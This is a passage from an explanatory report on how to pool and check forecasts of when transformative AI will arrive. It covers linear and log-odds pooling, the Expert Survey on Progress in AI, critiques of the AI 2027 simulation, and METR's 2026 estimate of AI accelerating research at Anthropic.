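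Quantile averaging produces a distribution that lies between the forecasts. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) gives an example with two bell curves, one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and the other with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their linear pool has two peaks, while their quantile average with equal weights is a single bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.375. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that quantile averaging keeps the forecasts' common shape if they differ only in location and scale.

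The better rule therefore depends on why the experts disagree. Suppose the early expert thinks present methods are enough for transformative AI and the late expert thinks they lack something fundamental. One of them is probably right, and neither theory gives much support to a wait of about 9.5 years. The linear pool represents that situation well. But if both experts use the same model and differ only over how fast computation will grow, the true growth rate could easily lie between their estimates, and averaging log years makes more sense.

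The log-odds pool makes most sense when each expert has seen different evidence about the same event. Evidence multiplies odds, so combining it on the odds scale is natural. But taking the geometric mean of the odds may produce a forecast that is too moderate.

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters have separate instruments that are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. Each forecaster gives either an 80% or a 20% chance of rain, and each is perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, the linear pool and the log-odds pool both give 80%. But it rains on 94% of those days, because two instruments that agree are stronger evidence than one.

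Forecasters correct for this by extremizing, or pushing the pooled probability away from 50%. The usual method raises the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1:

extremized odds(t) = odds(t)^a

In the rain example, setting a to 2 turns odds of 4 to 1 into odds of 16 to 1, which gives the correct probability of 94%. If both forecasters had used the same instrument, the correct a would be 1, because the second forecast would add no information.

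For arrival dates, extremizing leaves the median unchanged and shrinks both tails. With an a of 1.5, the log-odds pool's chance of arrival within five years falls from 12% to 5%, and its chance of arrival after 30 years falls from 2% to 0.3%. Extremizing is hard to justify for transformative AI, since the experts mostly read the same papers and look at the same trends. It also takes 50% as the neutral starting point. Nobody would start from even odds on both arrival within five years and arrival within 30, though even odds are reasonable for rain in a place where it rains every other day.

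### Tests on rain, growth and geopolitics

The rain example is a special case of a theorem. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two or more different, calibrated forecasts can't be calibrated. The average stays too close to the middle. For forecasts of dates, this makes the pooled distribution too spread out.

To correct this, they passed the linear pool through a second curve, the cumulative distribution of a beta distribution:

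F(t) = B_{α,β}[Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(t)]

Setting α and β to 1 leaves the pooled probability unchanged. Setting both to 2 turns a pooled probability x into 3x² − 2x³. In the two-expert example, this lowers the five-year chance from 39% to 33% and the chance of a wait over 30 years from 25% to 16%. Ranjan and Gneiting tried the method on forecasts of rain and snow from a statistical model and the American National Weather Service. They later extended it to full distributions in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011).

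Forecasters can also use it for the time until something happens. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) describes a version for two sources of weather forecasts, which needs training data to set α, β and the weights. There are no past arrivals of transformative AI to train on, so a forecaster has to guess how far to narrow the pool.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that when forecasters are, on average, realistic about their own uncertainty, the linear pool becomes more underconfident the more they disagree. For such forecasters, it also gives conditions under which quantile averaging is more confident than the linear pool without being overconfident, although a quantile average isn't perfectly calibrated either.

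Quantile averaging has also done well with real economic forecasts. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, tested it on forecasts of American GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging quantiles beat the linear pool both when the pool was too wide and when it was too narrow. The forecasters were predicting familiar quantities over a year or two, and had made the same kind of forecast many times.

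The best evidence for pooling odds comes from geopolitical forecasting. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää and colleagues (2014) pooled predictions from more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. They averaged the log-odds and multiplied the result by a single constant, which is the same as extremizing. This predicted the events better than several widely used alternatives. But the questions were yes-or-no and concerned fairly near events, and the researchers could choose the constant by looking at how such events had turned out. The same constant may not work for forecasting a date several decades away.

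Another approach is to give better forecasters more weight. In the classical model of Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, each expert first answers calibration questions. These concern quantities in the expert's own field that the analyst knows or soon will. For each one the expert states a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. The weight is then proportional to a product of two scores:

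wᵢ ∝ calibrationᵢ × informationᵢ

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. The information score is higher for narrower distributions. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

This weighting penalizes overconfidence heavily. Suppose that, over ten questions, one expert's 90% ranges contain nine of the answers and another's contain five. If the hits and misses fall fairly evenly on both sides of the medians, the experts' calibration scores are about 0.68 and 0.014. The second expert would have to be nearly fifty times as informative as the first to get equal weight.

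Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method on 33 professional studies. They set the weights with some of the calibration questions and scored the pooled forecasts on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 studies on a score that combined statistical accuracy with informativeness. It won because its distributions were about twice as informative, although they were less statistically accurate than those from equal weighting. That loss of accuracy is worrying for anyone who mainly cares about the tails.

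In 2008, Clemen found no clear advantage for performance weighting when he left out one calibration question at a time and predicted it from the others. Cooke replied that this procedure was biased against it. Even if Cooke was right, the method needs questions that distinguish good forecasters of transformative AI from bad ones. Questions about next year's benchmark scores might help, but nobody knows whether skill at those carries over to forecasting a date in the 2050s. The weights still matter, because in the two-expert example the linear pool's five-year chance rises to 58% if the early expert gets three quarters of the weight and falls to 20% if the late expert does.

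### When the experts are overconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting's theorem begins with calibrated forecasters, but most people's ranges are too narrow. That changes which rule does best.

In the worst case that Soll and Klayman found, ranges were 40% as wide as they should have been. Suppose this is true of both experts in the example, so that the proper log standard deviation is 1.75 instead of 0.7. The table compares the pools of their stated forecasts with the pools after this correction:

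| Rule | Within 5 years, as stated | Within 5 years, corrected | After 30 years, as stated | After 30 years, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 39% | 38% | 25% | 30% |
| Averaging log years | 18% | 36% | 5% | 26% |
| Log-odds pool | 12% | 35% | 2% | 24% |
| Averaging years | 4% | 25% | 20% | 37% |

After the correction, the first three rules give nearly the same result. The linear pool of the uncorrected forecasts was already close to that result because its excess width roughly cancelled out the experts' overconfidence. The log-odds pool of the uncorrected forecasts gave about a third of the corrected five-year chance and less than a tenth of the chance after 30 years.

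The linear pool only helps in this way if the experts disagree. If both had a median of 10 years and the same narrow range, every rule would return their shared forecast, with a 4% chance of arrival within three years, while the corrected figure would be 25%. Experts with similar views can be badly overconfident without the pool showing it.

The log-odds pool is also very sensitive to how sure the most extreme expert is. If the late expert's log standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 0.7, the log-odds pool's five-year chance falls from 12% to 2%, while the linear pool's falls only from 38.6% to 38.4%. An expert who says 0% brings the log-odds pool to zero, whatever the others think, which is a serious problem when people are careless with small probabilities.

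Averaging quantiles does not correct overconfidence. *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) warns that if the individual distributions are too narrow, their quantile average can be too narrow as well. Because published recommendations conflict, it treats the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles as an empirical question for each application. It also proposes averaging the cumulative distribution curves at an angle between vertical, which averages probabilities, and horizontal, which averages quantiles. Choosing the angle well requires results from past forecasts.

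### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The largest pool of AI forecasts, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, uses the linear rule. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 edition produced the 50% dates of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations.

According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), the team wrote to around 20,000 researchers who published at six leading venues, and about 15% took part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and participants were paid, which should have reduced the influence of people with strong opinions. Some groups still replied less often. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and expected machines to outperform people at every task 11 years earlier than the rest did. A representative sample might therefore have given a slightly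 earlier date.

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two parameters, to each person's answers. The curve can match two points exactly, but generally not all three that each person gave. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, Adamczewski (2024) shows a respondent who gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But most fits were acceptable, and replacing them with curves that matched all three points hardly changed the combined forecast.

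The form of the questions mattered far more, and not only for the question about all tasks. Some participants were asked how likely AI was to be able to do a retail salesperson's job by certain years, and the typical answer put the probability at 50% by 2043. Others were asked in which year the probability would reach certain levels, and 85% of them gave 2043 or earlier for the 50% level. Grace and colleagues didn't know which form was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. Some of the spread in the pooled forecasts therefore comes from how the questions were asked.

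The gap between tasks and occupations also appears in the raw answers. Among participants who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for all tasks and 70 for all occupations. The median answer for occupations was 100 years in the first edition, conducted seven years earlier and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

AI researchers didn't seem to realise how much they disagreed. AI Impacts asked them how much their own estimate of when AI would be able to do all tasks differed from the typical AI researcher's, and 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot". But when asked how likely AI was to reach that point within 40 years, 15% gave a chance of 10% or less and another 15% gave 95% or more.

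### Mean, median and the people who say never

Adamczewski tried to pool the survey's forecasts by the other rules, but most of the rules failed because a few participants had named enormous numbers of years. For a 90% chance that machines could do all tasks, the median answer was 50 years, while averaging the answers would have given 457,000 years.

The log-odds pool failed for the opposite reason. In almost every year, many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and a single such curve could force the pool to the same value. Some participants had also typed 0% or 100% themselves, so better curve-fitting would not have solved the problem.

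One remedy is to limit extreme probabilities before taking the geometric mean of the odds. Adamczewski tried several limits and found that, for this survey, keeping probabilities between about 10% and 90% roughly reproduced the linear pool. Adamczewski considered this quite an extreme restriction, since the survey had asked for dates at 10% and 90%. It may still be more accurate than taking every forecast of 0.1% literally.

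In the end Adamczewski preferred the median, which gives the same answer for probabilities and for dates and is immune to a few absurd answers. The reanalysis also combined the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight:

| Questions and pooling rule | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, linear pool | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, linear pool | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
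| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The paper by Grace and colleagues gives 2116 as the 50% date for occupations, slightly later than the reanalysis. The bottom row differs from the others in both its questions and its pooling rule, so the table does not isolate the effect of the median. But Adamczewski also compared the two rules on the same questions and found that the median consistently gives less probability than the mean to early dates and later overtakes it, which makes both tails thinner.

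The linear pool doesn't reach 80% until 2843 because it averages all the respondents' curves. By 2500, most of the curves put the automation of all occupations close to certain, but a substantial minority do not, and the average can't reach 80% until the minority's probabilities rise far enough. A median would not be affected by how far the minority's curves are from the rest.

The median, however, is unstable when opinion is polarised. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents near 0% for all occupations and another near 100%. Suppose 51 people in a group of 100 say 1% and 49 say 99%. The median is 1% and the mean is 49%. If two people switch from 1% to 99%, the median jumps to 99%, while the mean rises only to 51%. The mean would therefore be a better guide for anyone planning for such an event. Adamczewski had "very low" confidence that switching to the median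 was an improvement.

Showing the disagreement itself was the more useful change. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. A reader who sees only "20% by 2048" cannot tell that a quarter of the experts considered it almost impossible and another quarter thought it more likely than not.

Publishing separate dates for tasks and occupations also let readers choose which one to cite. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two results. Six gave only the earlier date, for tasks, and none gave only the date for occupations. Combining the questions prevents this, but no respondent was asked the combined question behind the resulting date of 2073.

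AI Impacts has since published the 2024 edition, titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. In any edition, a large sample is weak evidence that the dates are accurate, because more respondents make the average more precise but don't correct an error that most of the field shares. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

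### A headline that depended on a geometric mean

*"Dissolving" AI Risk*, which Froolow published on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022, estimates the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI rather than a date of arrival. But its headline figure of 1.6% depended on the same choice between averaging probabilities and averaging odds.

Froolow began with a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which split the risk into six steps, from building powerful AI systems to a catastrophe, and multiplied their probabilities. Froolow collected a range of people's estimates for each step. A simulation then drew the six probabilities at random and multiplied them, a method Sandberg and colleagues had applied to the Drake equation. Many draws gave a low risk and a few gave a very high one. The 1.6% was a geometric mean of the results.

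Critics objected that the geometric mean of the odds was the wrong average. If the draws represent different ways the world might be, the overall probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of the draws. Suppose there is a 90% chance that we live in a world where the risk is 1%, and a 10% chance that we live in one where it is 50%. Out of 1,000 such cases, the 900 safer worlds would produce 9 catastrophes on average and the 100 dangerous ones would produce 50, so the probability is 5.9%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 1.6%, the same as the headline figure, and an insurer who based premiums on it would collect too little to cover its expected claims.

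The simulation could not have lowered the overall risk by itself, because when a program draws each step independently, the arithmetic mean of the products equals the product of the average estimates, apart from sampling error. The same was true of the toy example about alien civilisations, but the question there was how likely an empty galaxy was, and the average does not give that probability. For a catastrophe, the arithmetic mean is already the probability of the event.

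Drawing each step's probability independently can also understate the risk if the same people are pessimistic about every step. Suppose one person gives two steps 90% each and another gives both 10%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Choosing a person at random for each step gives an average of 25%.

Froolow's distribution is useful because, if most of the danger comes from a minority of possible worlds, research that could show which kind we live in is especially valuable. But until someone does that research, people have to act on the overall probability across all possible worlds.

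### When to average probabilities and when to average odds

Within one forecaster's simulation, the right way to combine draws is always to average their probabilities. In the model T = G / g, each draw gives the milestone either a 100% or a 0% probability of arriving within three years, so the geometric mean of the odds is undefined. Averaging probabilities is also right when a forecaster gives weights to rival theories, as Cotra did with her biological anchors.

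When different people forecast the same event, averaging their log-odds can be better than averaging their probabilities. This suits forecasters who have separate evidence, have thought about whether they mean 1% or 0.1%, and have a record showing that their small numbers can be trusted. Adamczewski illustrates how much the last condition matters. The average of 10% and 1% is 5.5%, and the average of 10% and 0.1% is about 5.1%, so a tenfold difference in one expert's forecast barely changes the linear pool. The log-odds pool gives 3.2% and 1.0%. It makes better use of the second expert's forecast if there are good reasons for the 0.1%, but the linear pool is safer if the expert entered a small number without much thought.

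Averaging experts' probabilities and taking the geometric mean of their odds give similar results when the probabilities are moderate. Sarma and colleagues report a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. The average of these two probabilities is about 56%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 57%.

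Forecasts of transformative AI rarely meet the conditions for averaging odds, especially in the tails. The experts share most of their evidence, nobody has a track record of forecasting such an event, and many of their probabilities are close to zero or one. The linear pool is therefore the better default for arrival dates, even though it would produce too wide a distribution for a panel of calibrated experts. Publishing the log-odds figure beside the linear one, such as 12% next to 39%, shows readers how much of the early tail depends on the pooling rule.

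## Checking the model's structure and correcting for what it omits

Every draw in a simulation uses the same equations. The spread of dates therefore reflects doubt about the inputs but none about the equations, so it can look wide and still be too narrow. In the invented example, T = G / g assumes that every order of magnitude of effective compute takes as long to add as the last. Suppose instead that each takes 10% less time than the one before, perhaps because AI helps more and more with the research. If growth starts at 0.6 orders of magnitude a year in both cases, the waits are:

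| Gap G | Constant growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 6 | 10 years | 7.8 years |
| 18 | 30 years | 14.2 years |
| 50 | 83 years | 16.6 years |

Switching from constant to accelerating growth barely changes the early end of the forecast, but it limits the wait to at most 16.7 years, however large the gap. With constant growth, there is a 28% chance of a longer wait. Someone who runs only the accelerating model will never see such a wait, no matter how many samples they draw.

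The forecaster can run both models and weight their results. With equal weights, the chance of a wait over 16.7 years is 14%. The weights are guesses, but running only one model amounts to giving it a weight of 100%.

After varying the equations, the forecaster can test whether the output responds to inputs that should matter, run the model on past data, compare its results with those of independent methods, and then openly adjust the forecast for whatever the model still omits. A dispute over the simulation behind *AI 2027* shows what such checks can find.

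### A curve that reaches infinity

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the simulation's code. The simulation used two methods to forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extrapolated AI's time horizon, which here means the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that AI can complete with an 80% success rate. The horizon started at 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while a fellow forecaster thought a month and a half was enough.

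Each of them gave a probability of about 40% to ordinary exponential growth and about 40% to a faster curve. On the faster curve, the first doubling took 4.5 months at the median and each later one took 10% less time than the last. If T₀ is the length of the first doubling and α is the fraction by which each one shrinks, the time needed for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

t = T₀ × [1 − (1 − α)ⁿ] / α

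As n increases, (1 − α)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even an infinite number of doublings takes only T₀ / α, or 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. Solving for n gives the horizon H at time t, where H₀ is the starting horizon:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt / T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

With an α of 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6, and H grows without limit as t approaches 45 months. After that the formula gives no meaningful horizon. The critic used it to calculate the horizon in 2030 and got a complex number.

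The starting horizon, H₀, has no effect on the date at which the curve reaches infinity, so AI's present ability hardly matters to the forecast. The table shows how long AI takes to reach a ten-year horizon from three starting points, counting a year as 2,000 working hours and leaving out any speed-up from AI doing research:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
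|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 22.2 | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Making AI 60 billion times worse at the start delays the milestone by more than 13 years on the ordinary exponential but by only 8 months on the faster curve. When someone tried this in the real code, replacing 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The median moved later, to 2035, presumably because many draws used slower curves, so the fault mainly affected the early part of the distribution.

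The critic acknowledged that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a few years. But the original code also fixed α at exactly 10% in every draw, even though α is one of the simulation's most influential inputs. With a 15-minute start, an α of 5% gives 51 months and an α of 15% gives 28.

### Inputs that did nothing, and a run into the past

The second method began with the date at which AI would match the best human score, 1.5, on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve through past scores, levelling off at an assumed limit of 2.0. It reported that limits from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference, but all of those limits are above 1.5. With a limit of 1.4, the curve would never have reached the target.

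The code used date ranges that each forecaster entered by hand, not the fitted curve. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. New RE-Bench scores could therefore have changed the curve completely without changing the forecast. Lifland said the fit had informed the ranges. The critic had called this part of the write-up a falsehood, but withdrew the word after finding the ranges in one of the write-up's tables.

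The model included a factor for how much AI speeds up AI research, which rose as AI improved. The critic also ran the model backwards, which implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. To match that estimate, the speed-up at the superhuman coder stage would have had to be just 1.17x, which would have removed most of the acceleration from the forecast.

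A model that passes this test may still be wrong about the future, because very different curves can fit the same data. METR's time-horizon measurements then consisted of 11 points. The critic drew six curves through them, each of which fits if one accepts some plausible reason for ignoring particular points:

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
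| Each doubling 10% shorter, plus AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gently accelerating growth | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at the 2019–2025 pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off | Never | Never |

The critic endorsed none of these and did not consider them equally likely. They are still a useful first test of a simulation. If its range excludes several of them, the forecaster should be able to explain why.

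Testing a model on data held back from fitting is stricter than checking how well it fits all the data. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted the held-back data. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which seemed to come from reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering). This kind of test can show that growth has sped up, but it is much less useful for choosing between two accelerating curves that stay close together until 2028 and then separate.

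Even checking the *AI 2027* story against later events involved a modelling choice about how to average the results. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on quantitative measures at about 65% of the story's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%.

### What the authors conceded

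Lifland and Kokotajlo paid the critic $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the choice of growth curve was fairly arbitrary and that the model should ideally include uncertainty about it. Lifland also accepted that a widely shared graph did not represent the simulation's output. He withdrew one argument for accelerating growth, based on companies releasing models sooner after training them, because the critic had shown that it supported the opposite conclusion.

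They did not accept that these faults overturned their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland also defended faster-than-exponential growth, arguing that going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks may require many new skills, while going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably requires few. He found the critic's alternative curve less plausible than the original. Their reply first said that the corrections would not move their median significantly, but they later changed it to say that the corrections might.

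When the AI Futures Project replaced the simulation in December 2025, its median date for full coding automation became three to five years later. Most of that shift came from changing how the model handled AI's contribution to research before full automation, and less came from new evidence. Rewriting the equations moved the date more than a typical year of news does. In 2026, however, the group's forecasts moved most of the way back to the earlier date. The critic was right about much of the old simulation's code, but the date that code produced may still turn out to be roughly right.

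### How much easier each doubling gets

The new AI Futures Model still required an assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. Changing this parameter can move the model's date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement over it as a major weakness of the time-horizon method, along with doubt about whether any finite horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder.

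They came to prefer coding uplift partly because the shape of the curve matters much less there. The reason is the number of doublings. Going from 15 minutes to ten years takes 16.3, whereas Kokotajlo's estimates for uplift required only 4.25:

| Each successive doubling takes | Time horizon, first doubling 4.5 months | Coding uplift, first doubling 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 5% longer | 109 months | 23 months |
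| The same time | 73 months | 21 months |
| 5% less time | 51 months | 20 months |
| 10% less time | 37 months | 18 months |
| 15% less time | 28 months | 17 months |

The range is nearly seven years in the first case and about six months in the second. When people cannot agree on the shape of a curve, a forecaster does better to find a quantity already close to its target than to argue for a particular shape.

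### Independent methods

The two methods behind *AI 2027* were not independent, because the second reused the time-horizon curve from the first. A fault in the curve would affect both, so their agreement is not evidence that the curve is right.

The AI Futures Project compared its December 2025 model with a less direct benchmark, an extrapolation of AI revenue. The leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, their revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. With its median inputs, the model predicted full coding automation in 2032.

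The revenue method has two weaknesses. Fast-growing industries normally slow down long before they take over the economy, and nobody knows how much revenue corresponds to each milestone. The second weakness has a limited effect, because at 4.1-fold growth a tenfold error in the target changes the date by only about 20 months. The comparison is useful mainly because revenue and coding tests are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

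### Adjusting the result by hand

After these checks, forecasters usually still think the model leaves something out. In December 2025, Lifland's simulation gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he published mid-2032 as his own forecast. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His two main reasons were a possible shortage of training data and mistakes in the model that nobody had found yet.

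Not all of his adjustments made the forecast more conservative. Because the simulation left out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy, he raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%. Kokotajlo's intuition was that the Automated Coder was less than five years away, but he mostly accepted the model's later dates instead of adjusting them.

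It is fair to ask whether a simulation is worth running if its author can then move the answer by a year and a half. One way to discipline the adjustment is to write it as a mixture, where q is the probability that the model is seriously wrong:

adjusted probability = (1 − q) × model's probability + q × probability if the model is wrong

Halstead's cut from nearly 90% to 80% for an Automated Coder by January 2035 fits this form. If the probability would be 40% were the model broken, the cut implies a q of 20%. Readers can then argue about whether 20% is too high or too low, which is easier than arguing about an unexplained adjustment.

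The direction of an adjustment also needs a reason. A data shortage would delay progress, so allowing for it should make the forecast later. Undiscovered mistakes could make the forecast too early or too late, so they justify a wider range more clearly than a later median. Lifland could answer that a milestone can't arrive before today but can arrive decades later than forecast, so most of the extra width has to be on the late side.

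Lifland could also cite his experience with the *AI 2027* simulation, where he had moved a median of December 2028 to 2030. By December 2025 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, but eleven months later he expected AI to replace even the best human researchers in 2027, which made the unadjusted date look better again. A single forecast can't show whether someone's adjustments help, but publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted forecasts every time, as Lifland did, at least makes it possible to find out.

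### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The largest correction came from outside the model. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous rate, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

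The number comes from Anthropic's index of its models' capabilities, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so here too the interval left out uncertainty from the choice of method. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. To explain that gap, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, both of which fall outside the interval.

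Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, though the unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

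If AI doubles the overall pace of progress, it must make researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that training compute is growing no faster than before, so algorithms must supply all the extra growth by improving two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if labour and computing matter equally, labour has to become four to nine times as productive, the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra arrives at a very uncertain figure of about 10x. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12x.

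In August, Kokotajlo's median estimate for coding uplift was 2x. If the uplift was really 10x by November, the three-input model leaves only 1.1 doublings, or five to six months, before an Automated Coder.

### The November revision

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. They took the report to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Attributing 80% of the increase to AI gives a similar figure, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is 1.72. They noted that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Its probability had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's simulation, the most aggressive of the ones they ran in August.

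To update the forecast, they left the model and its input distributions alone, and kept only the runs in which AI's contribution matched the new estimate. In the runs that remained, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. They also tried several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, matching runs only | February 2027 |
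| AI's research judgement, growing at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| AI's research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of labour uplift, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

In the second row, allowing for uncertainty in the parameters changes the date by two months. The methods give dates about 16 months apart. In the third row, the earlier date comes from assuming that AI was contributing almost nothing a year before, and the later one from accepting the staff's own reports.

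The filtered model gives an earlier date than the simple extrapolation of research judgement because it lets further automation speed up progress and because most of the surviving runs start with more capable AI. In the median surviving run, AI in September 2026 was already as good as a typical human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments.

### The risks of keeping only matching runs

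Discarding runs that contradict new evidence is sound in principle, and Davidson did something similar when he redrew inputs that implied too much automation in 2023. It becomes risky when very few runs remain. If Kokotajlo's simulation had 10,000 runs, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7x. In those runs, several inputs happened to take extreme values at once, so the new forecast depends on the tails of distributions that the forecasters probably chose by thinking about the middle.

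Such runs may also match the evidence for the wrong reason. If real AI systems in September 2026 were not as good as a typical researcher at choosing experiments, most of the surviving runs are wrong about what AI could do. Forecasters can guard against this by requiring the runs to match more facts. When Lifland and colleagues also required an acceleration of 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted dates became later, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in the remaining runs than in most of the runs that had to match only November.

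A surprise this large is also evidence against the model's equations. Suppose a forecaster had been 90% sure of the model's structure, which gave the observed acceleration a 4% chance, and had put the other 10% on another structure that gave it a 30% chance. Multiplying each weight by the corresponding chance gives 0.036 and 0.030, so the weight on the other structure should rise from 10% to 45%. Filtering, by contrast, keeps the weight on any other structure at zero. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been wrong, in both its parameters and its structure, but reached no strong conclusions in a post they deliberately published in a hurry.

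Lastly, the 1.7x estimate is uncertain. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, METR's loose range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.24 to 2.6. Suppose we treat that as an 80% range on a logarithmic scale, and that the model originally gave the same quantity a median of 1.25x and a 4% chance of exceeding 1.7x. Combining the two by Bayes' rule gives a best estimate of about 1.4x. Someone who distrusts the old model, or who finds the staff reports persuasive, would choose a higher number. Keeping only the runs near 1.7x ignores the possibility that METR's estimate was too high. The alternative is to keep every run and weight each one by how probable it makes METR's result.

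Lifland and colleagues considered the slower methods as well as the February 2027 estimate, and their published view was that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive at some point that year. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of one arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thought some people were overreacting to a single report after ignoring months of similar statements from the companies, and warned that small changes in an assumed rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

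## How AI forecasters' probabilities have compared with events

Events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 4% chance still happen one time in 25, so the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic doesn't by itself show that Kokotajlo's simulation was badly calibrated. Judging calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes and a way to score the whole distribution as well as its median.

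### Scoring a distribution

The simplest check is coverage, the share of a forecaster's ranges that contain the true value. For 80% ranges, coverage should be 80%. But a forecaster who knows nothing can score about 80% by giving four extremely wide ranges for every extremely narrow one.

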